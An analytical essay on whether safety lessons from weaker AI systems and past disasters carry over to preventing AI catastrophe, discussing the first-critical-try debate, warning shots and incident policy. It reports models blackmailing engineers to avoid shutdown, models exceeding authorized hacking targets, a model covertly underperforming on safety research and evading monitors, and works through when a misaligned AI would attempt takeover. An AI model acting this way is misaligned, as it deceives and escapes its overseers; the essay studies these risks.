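Survivors might underestimate a danger because they can only study a past that somebody survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period. If it happens, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving.

Of 100 hypothetical planets like Earth, 50 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them. The other 50 have one, and people survive on five. Only five of the 55 planets with survivors have signs of an eruption, so survivors who studied the rocks would estimate its chance at one in 11, or about 9%. The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would ever find signs of one, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues call the disasters that survivors could not have observed the "anthropic shadow".

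Some people feared that particle colliders might set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that the Earth and the Moon have survived more violent collisions from cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be alive to see any other result. They prefer the method in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), which uses the date when the Earth formed. If such reactions often destroyed whole regions of space, observers would be more likely to live on a planet that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

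Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that life's long survival is a second piece of evidence, because life probably would not have lasted so long if eruptions were common and deadly. He argues that when survivors consider both pieces of evidence, the effects cancel out, and the frequency they observe is a good estimate of the true one.

Suppose survivors in the volcano example look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. They want to know whether the true chance of an eruption per period is one in 11, the rate in the record, or one in two, which they might fear because of the anthropic shadow.

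Among worlds where people survived, a record of two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the true chance is one in two than if it is one in 11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues point out. But people are about 79,000 times more likely to survive all 22 periods if the true chance is one in 11. Together, the two comparisons favour one in 11 by a factor of about 5,000. Thomas considers using only the first comparison a form of base-rate neglect, like a doctor interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

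He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would exist whether or not people on Earth had survived. She could reasonably conclude from how long life has lasted that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same conclusion, even though they could not have observed their own extinction.

Thomas's argument seems right, but it depends on how to reason when an event affects how many people ever exist, which is disputed. He thinks people should apply known chances in the ordinary way, as they would to a coin toss, but he expects this step to be controversial. Philosophers who reason from the position of someone who does not yet know which person they are can reach a different answer.

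Survival bias may make little practical difference for a record as long as humanity's. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several ways it might have affected their estimate. In the simplest, where the ability to do science could arise by chance at any time, correcting for the bias changed their limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. The bias became severe only if developing science took a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they considered implausible.

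The dispute matters even less for AI because the record is so short. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards, and they note that deep history is generally little help in assessing dangers that people create. Even if Thomas is right that the absence of a past catastrophe counts fully as evidence, four years of chatbots provide very little evidence. Most of the AI systems used in those years were also too weak to cause a permanent catastrophe, so their record does not show what a system capable of causing one would do.

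## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

Developers can learn from today's AI systems without waiting for years of safe use, by putting them in difficult situations, watching how they fail and changing how they train the next ones. But all of these systems are too weak to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, and people may one day have to rely on these lessons for a system that is strong enough to cause one. Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first time an AI system is able to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if its alignment has failed. Several of his critics agree that such a moment is likely but disagree with him about how much people can learn before it.

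### The first-critical-try argument

Yudkowsky made the argument in a list of "lethalities" in June 2022, and he and Soares made it again in their 2025 book. It has four premises:

- Developers will eventually build AI systems that could kill everyone, and would succeed if they tried.
- Until then, developers can test their alignment methods only on systems whose failures people survive.
- The two situations differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
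- Nobody understands AI systems well enough to predict what the difference will do.

If all four are true, the methods will probably fail on the first critical try, and nobody will be left to improve them. In 2022, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful system that did one enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He therefore thinks the hard part is leaving any survivors at all, a much weaker demand than making AI systems perfectly good.

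The book calls the two situations "Before" and "After". Its online supplement, which a commenter quoted under Barak's *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the difference with people who are considering making their co-worker Bob dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so even a dishonest Bob has good reason to behave. He can use the army to intimidate parliament only after he becomes the real dictator and takes command of it.

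The AI system may also change as it becomes more capable, which Yudkowsky compares to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for most of history people's desires served that end fairly well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, and their desires no longer served it as well. He expects that a sharp rise in AI capability could likewise break several safety properties at about the same time.

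Engineers sometimes succeed without a second chance, but they usually understand what they are building. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes the loss of the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

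Having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt. They had practised in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The Moon's gravity was the same for the rehearsal as for the landing, whereas an AI system might behave differently once it could take over. The argument therefore depends mostly on how similar the safe tests are to the situation in which a takeover is possible.

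### Whether small steps are enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this claim to the much stronger one that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems. He mainly rejects the premise that these experiments differ so much from the critical try, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases instead of making one big leap.

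Christiano also thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, since developers choose what to reward. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, although the method could break down far beyond that range.

Yudkowsky replies in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability* that he never said people could learn nothing. He says NASA learned from earlier probes and the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons, but they were not enough. Commenters on the essay concluded that the dispute is about how much carries over. One of them objected that the essay's historical examples cannot show how much would carry over for AI.

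In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier says she thinks the book relies on an unstated assumption that AI will jump suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly strong. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will have more than one chance. Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that even smooth progress eventually reaches a point where people can no longer survive a failure. He adds that the AI in the book's story can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. In his view, people who fail with weaker systems have been attempting a related and probably easier goal.

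Moving to more capable AI in small steps can reduce risk if developers retest their alignment method at each step. In a hypothetical example, the method has a 5% chance of breaking with each new generation of AI, and the tenth generation from now is the first that could take over. If developers never check the method, it has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten steps. If they retest it every time and repair whatever has broken, only the last step is dangerous, and the risk that the method fails by the tenth generation falls from about 40% to 5%.

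This is a large improvement, and Collier and Christiano are right to emphasize it, but it depends on the last step being like the other nine. If the system behaves differently once it has a realistic chance of winning, the last step might carry a 50% risk, and dividing the process into a hundred smaller steps would not help.

Responding to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asked how pessimists can be sure that all the work people do beforehand will be insufficient, even with help from AI systems and any extra time they gain. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be sure that it would be sufficient. Neither side has a good answer, which is a reason to doubt both very high and very low estimates of the risk.

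### Whether a misaligned system would wait

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks people will see dangerous behaviour well before a takeover. In his version of the story, there are many generations of Bobs. They start as interns and become managers, then mayors, and only much later could one of them run a country. For the danger to stay hidden, every Bob would have to conceal his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. He accepts that people might explain the failures away, but says they would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

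One reply is that a capable system would see that revealing its aims early is a bad strategy. Another is that developers could fix every attempt they noticed and still miss the one that mattered. They could fully test their monitoring only when an AI system really could take over, because that situation is hard to fake.

Whether a misaligned system has reason to delay a takeover attempt depends on what it expects to happen later. Suppose it has a 20% chance of succeeding today and would have a 95% chance after two more years of progress. If it is 50% likely to still be running then with the same goals, waiting gives it a 47.5% chance overall, which beats trying now. But if it has only a 10% chance of lasting two years because developers will probably replace it within months, waiting gives it a 9.5% chance. It then does better to try now, and it will probably fail and alert people to the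 danger.

Frequent replacement could therefore produce more warnings, unless successive models have the same goals, in which case an early model would lose little by leaving the attempt to a later one. Barak doubts that a model would identify with its successors in this way. The calculation also assumes a system that weighs its chances carefully and cares about nothing else, and there may be no such system.

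Christiano argues that training selects against AI systems that hide their abilities until later, because developers constantly reward impressive work. He therefore expects developers to see AI systems do slightly less impressive things before anyone builds one that can invent a decisive weapon.

They also disagree about deception. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky suggests that around half of the alignment problems of very advanced AI might appear only after systems start to deceive their developers, when the problems would be harder to notice. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, in weaker systems. He argues that if they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, and if they fail, those problems hardly matter because deception alone would be enough for disaster.

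### AI systems that check one another

Christiano also hopes that AI systems can check each other's work. Developers could train one system until it was good at finding convincing objections to another's proposals. The checker wouldn't have to be loyal to people, as long as training could make it compete. If this worked, one misaligned system could not take over, so a single failure would not have to be fatal.

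Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to make a deal with each other that leaves people out. Harms quotes a passage from the book about how its story could have included thousands of superhuman AI systems, all waiting for the same day. Yudkowsky suggests that systems could cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano doubts that early systems could do this, because he expects the code to be too messy for them to understand much better than people do.

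Even if Christiano is right about cooperation, the checking system also has to work the first time. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a Mars lander that engineers could repair by sending new software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so nobody could correct the error. AI monitors could fail in a similar way if they shared a flaw with the systems they were monitoring, which is more likely when one company trains them all.

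### Training that carried over and training that did not

The best recent evidence on how alignment training carries over comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then looked for training that would change this behaviour in older Claude models.

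Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports the results of a comparison in which researchers trained a model on good responses, either with or without the ethical reasoning behind them.

| Training | Rate of blackmail on the test |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% |
| Good responses without the reasoning | 15% |
| The same responses with the reasoning | 3% |

Another approach used training material quite unlike the test. People facing ethical dilemmas asked the AI for advice, rather than the AI facing a dilemma itself. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice reduced the model's misbehaviour to about zero, working as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

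ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that more varied training also helped. When the researchers added tools and different instructions to ordinary chat training, the model improved on the test by a small but significant amount, even though it never had to use the tools or act on its own.

These results support Christiano's view that people can study in advance which lessons carry over. The training on advice changed behaviour in a situation it had never covered, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. However, training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without improving the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test score would have thought the problem was largely solved. None of the models had a realistic chance of taking over, so even the best result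 shows only how lessons carry over from one safe situation to another.

The same training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about how the models were supposed to behave, then put them through alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their documents had differed. Developers can use this to influence what a model learns, but it also means a method proven on one model may not have the same effect on another with different earlier training.

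Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside the models, which Yudkowsky says developers don't understand well enough. But Yudkowsky also warned in his 2022 list that training a model until a detector finds no bad thoughts may partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

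### A new failure in a newer model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of developers fixing one failure and finding another in the same model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorized to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%, both without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

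In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, researchers gave Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so tests on it would not have revealed the problem.

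The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for example, and OpenAI says open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The concern is that the underperformance was hidden. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company didn't find the exact cause.

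This is some evidence against Christiano's claim that training selects against AI systems that hide their abilities. The evidence is limited because training may have rewarded other kinds of work much more than safety research, and because Astra's behaviour was nothing like a plan to take over. The case also supports Barak, since people noticed the failure while it was still small. Both sides can cite the case because a new problem appeared with a new model and people found it in time to study it.

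Astra may also be harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it could evade monitors that read its written reasoning. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers told it to evade them, and the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research concluded, for this reason, that its own tests of the model were only weak evidence. The 0% score on the Hugging Face test is encouraging, but it could partly reflect Astra detecting that it was being tested.

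METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. A safety case that depends on limited capabilities can't carry over to a stronger system. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version made METR think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

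### When models improve faster than remedies

How quickly developers release stronger models affects how much they can learn from weaker ones. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

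Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The two reports could both be right, because they cover different companies and measures. However, in an interview published at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

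Faster AI progress leaves less time to develop and adopt a remedy after a failure, unless remedies speed up as well. The table uses invented figures for a remedy that takes four months to develop and eight to adopt. Its last column shows how much AI progress has happened by the time the remedy is adopted, measured in months at the old speed.

| Speed of AI progress | Developing the remedy | Adopting it | Progress in the meantime |
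|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Twice as fast, with no help from AI on the remedy | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| Twice as fast, with AI halving the development time | 2 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| Four times as fast, with AI cutting development to a quarter | 1 month | 8 months | 36 months |
| Four times as fast, with adoption also cut to a quarter | 1 month | 2 months | 12 months |

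AI help with the research makes little difference if adoption stays slow. Companies have to retrain models and replace old versions, and regulators may have to agree to new rules. This can take time even when everyone knows what to do. MacAskill is more optimistic about AI than Yudkowsky, but he still expects three to five years of progress in one year once AI fully automates AI research. The table's last two rows are near the middle of that range.

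Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research. There is some early support for this. In an August 2026 project that Anthropic describes in *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people already knew how to measure these failures, and Anthropic says measuring the success of alignment research in general is enormously difficult. If other models covertly underperform on safety research, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, AI could also speed up dangerous work more than safety work.

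Developers may not know which model will be the first critical try. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. Slowing down gives developers more time to study each generation of models, but it helps much less if they can't tell which results to worry about.

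### Lessons about misuse

Lessons about people who misuse AI should carry over more easily than lessons about AI systems with goals of their own. Criminals usually attack as soon as they can profit, rather than waiting until they can destroy civilization, so defenders see many small attacks first. A thief's goals also don't change when the model gets stronger, whereas a stronger model may not have the same goals as a weaker one.

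Many defences against misuse don't depend on how an AI system behaves. A hospital that keeps a clean copy of its records offline can restore them after an attack, whichever model the attacker used. A laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous genetic material can refuse an order whether the customer used a textbook, an old chatbot or the newest one. By contrast, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a kind of alignment training, so developers have to check that it still works in each new model. It also doesn't protect against someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals.

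A defence can stop the same share of attacks as AI systems get stronger and still leave people less safe, because more people may be able to attempt one. If screening stops 90% of attempts, ten out of 100 people who try will succeed, but if a better model lets 300 people try, 30 will. Stronger models could also help attackers evade the screening, for example by designing a dangerous sequence that the software doesn't recognize. Defenders would then have to keep improving the screening, but they could test each improvement on harmless examples without giving anyone a real chance to cause a pandemic.

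The same defences would help against an AI system acting on its own, at least while it still needed banks, laboratories and other people's computers. A company that made it harder for criminals to rent servers with false documents would also make it harder for an escaped model to do so. Yudkowsky doubts that this protection would last against a superintelligence, because it could use principles that people don't know. He compares the problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air came out cold, and they wouldn't know how to defend themselves against a weapon that was equally unfamiliar.

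## Whether governments and companies learn from disasters

People can know exactly how an AI system failed and still do nothing about it. For a disaster to make the next one less likely, people must notice the event and agree on its cause. Someone must then take responsibility for the problem, adopt a remedy, and keep it in place after public attention fades.

Failure at any of these five steps can waste the lesson, and disasters differ a great deal in which step goes wrong.

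### When a disaster changes policy

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a wider problem. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change public policy and others do not. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on this research, a focusing event can expose a policy failure, mobilize people who want change, and open a "window of opportunity" for it. The effect varies over time and across policy areas.

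The political opening after a disaster helps most when somebody already has a proposal. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. The spill ended the deadlock, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, whose main ideas predated the spill. Among other things, the act required new tankers to have double hulls.

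Governments also need to accumulate experience to learn from disasters. The Scholars Strategy Network's page *Thomas A. Birkland* summarizes his later model, in which governments improve after a disaster by drawing on what they learned from previous ones. Places where disasters recur therefore have an advantage. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that specialists know about the earthquake threat outside California, but the public there is much less aware of it.

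Companies with money to lose can delay agreement on what caused a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding whether to act. The report doesn't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they too know far more about their products than any government does.

### Aviation, Chernobyl and COVID-19

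Three well-known cases show how differently the five steps can go.

| Step | Commercial aviation | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | Usually within hours | Two days, when a Swedish power station detected the radiation | Weeks: doctors saw cases in December 2019, and the WHO declared an emergency on January 30, 2020 |
| Agreeing on the cause | Independent investigators publish a report | Experts changed their main explanation after six years | Scientists and governments still dispute the origin |
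| Taking responsibility | Regulators can order airlines and manufacturers to act | A Soviet court jailed the plant's managers in 1987 | No government or laboratory has accepted it |
| Adopting a remedy | Changes to aircraft, training and procedures | Safer reactors and an early-warning treaty | Vaccines, new health rules and a treaty |
| Keeping it in place | Risk fell about 39-fold in 50 years | Mostly kept, but some countries also gave up nuclear power | Partial, with too little money |

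An airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines achieved this through thousands of small corrections. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

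Regulators responded by ordering airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report mistakes. It has since received more than 2 million reports. International rules help by separating crash investigations from blame, so people have less reason to hide what they know.

Even when this system identifies much of the cause of a crash, it can act too late to prevent another. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The American regulator soon knew that the plane's software had played a part, and in December it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded them only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia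 in March 2019, killing 157 people.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Soviet officials told foreign experts that summer that the operators had broken the rules. In 1992 an international panel put much more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet engineers had seen warning signs of these faults at other reactors in 1975 and 1983, but nobody had fixed them. After the disaster, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type, and none has had a comparable accident. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed on a treaty that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

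People still disagree about whether the retreat from nuclear power was also a good lesson. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last two reactors in 1990. Supporters of the retreat cite the risk of accidents, the waste and the cost. Critics reply that countries burned more coal and gas instead, and that the resulting air pollution kills people every year, though not in a single disaster. High costs had slowed reactor building in several countries before 1986, so Chernobyl explains only part of the decline.

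COVID-19 was a much larger disaster than either of the others, with an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Governments made some reforms in response. Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025, with a new "pandemic emergency" alert. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. But it left the hardest question, how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. Countries can sign the agreement only once they have adopted the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

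Funding for pandemic preparedness also fell short. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which opened that year, raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a tenth of the estimated need for that period. In August 2025, less than six years after the pandemic began, the US government cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, although the technology had worked against COVID-19 and produced some of the fastest-developed vaccines for it.

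### Why frequent, limited accidents teach more

Frequent accidents let people check their explanations. If an airline thinks tired pilots cause hard landings, it can change their shifts and see within a year whether hard landings become rarer. But after a single pandemic, people who blame a laboratory and people who blame a market can both keep their opinions for decades, because there may never be another case to test them on.

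Investigators also need practice. A country with several serious aviation incidents every year can employ full-time specialists who know how to read a flight recorder. Few people spend their careers investigating the origins of pandemics, and those who do may depend on a government that does not want the origin found. Limited accidents also leave investigators, factories and courts intact, which a global catastrophe may not.

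Frequent failures alone are not enough for governments and companies to learn. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, mostly one or two at a time, and most of these deaths get little attention outside the local area. Plane crashes are rare enough to shock people, and if near misses count, there are enough cases to study. Governments and companies seem to learn best from many small failures that people must report, along with an occasional larger one that shows why reporting matters.

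AI incidents have some of these advantages. Developers can repeat a test on a model, which nobody can do with a pandemic. But they can keep the results private, and weaker systems may fail for different reasons than stronger ones.

### Whether an AI warning shot would work

People who worry about extinction from AI have long debated whether a smaller disaster, which they call a "warning shot", would change policy in time. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo (2020) counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. His example is an AI system that tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it.

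Kokotajlo doubted this would happen. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between a system too weak to frighten people and one too strong to fail, and he expected a system in that range to wait. He put the chance of a system gambling on a small chance of success instead at about 5%.

One commenter replied that by this standard COVID-19 would not count as a warning shot for pandemics either. The commenter expected many smaller events, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI soldiers deserting, and thought these would make the problem clear to most people. So far that prediction looks closer to the truth. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were capable enough to alarm people but nowhere near able to take over the world. Three state lawmakers called the behaviour "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish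 safety pact* (2026).

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares argued from COVID-19 that even a huge warning would do little. He described pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Some researchers do "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Hardly anyone makes money from this work, so it should be far easier to restrict than AI. Yet after a pandemic that killed millions, he saw no sign of a global ban. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI disaster has to explain why they would do better than they did after COVID-19.

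Commenters offered counterexamples. Governments spent heavily to fix the Y2K computer date bug before it could do much harm, paid to secure nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and now track asteroids that could hit Earth. They also acted quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One commenter who had worked on policy added that campaigners often expect major legislation to take six to ten years. Another, based in Britain, had found it easy to influence pandemic policy.

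The timing supports that commenter to some extent. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, an American executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, but it is still a response. Soares's argument may be stronger as a point about speed, since a five-year delay could be too long for AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, as chips spread, methods become more efficient and companies release dangerous models. People may not know when this has happened.

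*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, lists criteria for an event to serve as a warning shot and applies them to several possible disasters. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People also have to attribute it to AI and respond with hostility to further AI development, and a workable policy has to be available.

| Event | Main reason it might not lead to limits on AI |
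|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | Investigators might never show that AI was involved |
| AI that makes an army much more effective | Other governments would want the same thing |
| Armed robots controlling crowds | People might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Companies and governments might buy more AI for defence |

One of its cases is Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. In May 2021 criminals locked the company's billing systems. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom and shut the pipeline, which caused queues at petrol stations. Only three weeks later, American regulators ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, even though the attack had physically hurt nobody. The order made pipelines more resilient but did not limit the tools attackers use. An AI disaster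 could similarly lead to good rules for hospitals or laboratories but leave AI development unchanged.

The opposing argument is that strict rules are politically impossible without a visible disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV (*Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*) that the head of an AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive did not expect governments to step in before then. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed executive's opinion, and that executive's own company could cause such a disaster.

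### Learning the wrong lesson

After September 11, the US government reorganized its emergency services around terrorism. Birkland and a colleague studied Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,300 people in 2005, and found that this shift had eroded the government's ability to manage natural disasters.

The easiest wrong lesson to draw from an AI disaster would be that a single company was to blame. If regulators closed a firm whose model had caused a deadly accident, its competitors might still use the same training methods, and some would hire its engineers. Within weeks of OpenAI disclosing its models' intrusion, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations, which showed that the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

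A disaster could also speed up a military race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who each decide whether to deploy advanced AI first. If the winner's system fails, both suffer the disaster, so each has to compare the expected harm from winning with the expected harm from losing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each of two competing countries, and that either country's system has a 10% chance of causing one. The expected loss is 10 whichever country wins the race, so it gives neither a reason to hold back. If a warning shot convinces both that the loss would be 200, the expected loss rises to 20 whichever country wins, which still gives neither a reason to hold back. Now suppose one government believes its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. Winning would reduce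 its expected loss by 10 if a disaster meant a loss of 100, but by 20 if it meant a loss of 200, so the warning shot gives that government a stronger reason to race.

The model leaves out the option both would prefer, which is for neither to deploy. If they could agree on that and check each other's compliance, the prospect of a more harmful disaster would make the agreement more attractive. The paper accepts that a severe enough event could lead regulators to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for harm to others.

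### Why nobody should hope for a disaster

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects hoping for warning shots. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she calls this hope callous and says it distracts people from preventing disasters. She also doubts that warning shots would work. In her example, an AI system that controls intensive care equipment decides that patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people argue about end-of-life care instead.

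Elmore thinks people recognize a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next. That requires the same public education that campaigners would do without a disaster. A commenter partly disagreed, since campaigners who expect sudden opportunities might have detailed proposals ready and build relationships with officials, though this doesn't require anyone to wish for deaths any more than public education does.

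Permitting a preventable disaster would be worse than hoping for one. The people who allowed it would share responsibility for the deaths, and the public would have good reason to distrust their advice. They also could not be sure that the disaster would stay small, or that a government would give up the emergency powers it took. People can often get the same evidence more safely. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model clearly trying to bypass security measures and escape could be an adequate warning without anyone being hurt.

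### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Europe and California both required AI companies to report serious incidents before there had been a major AI disaster. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office.

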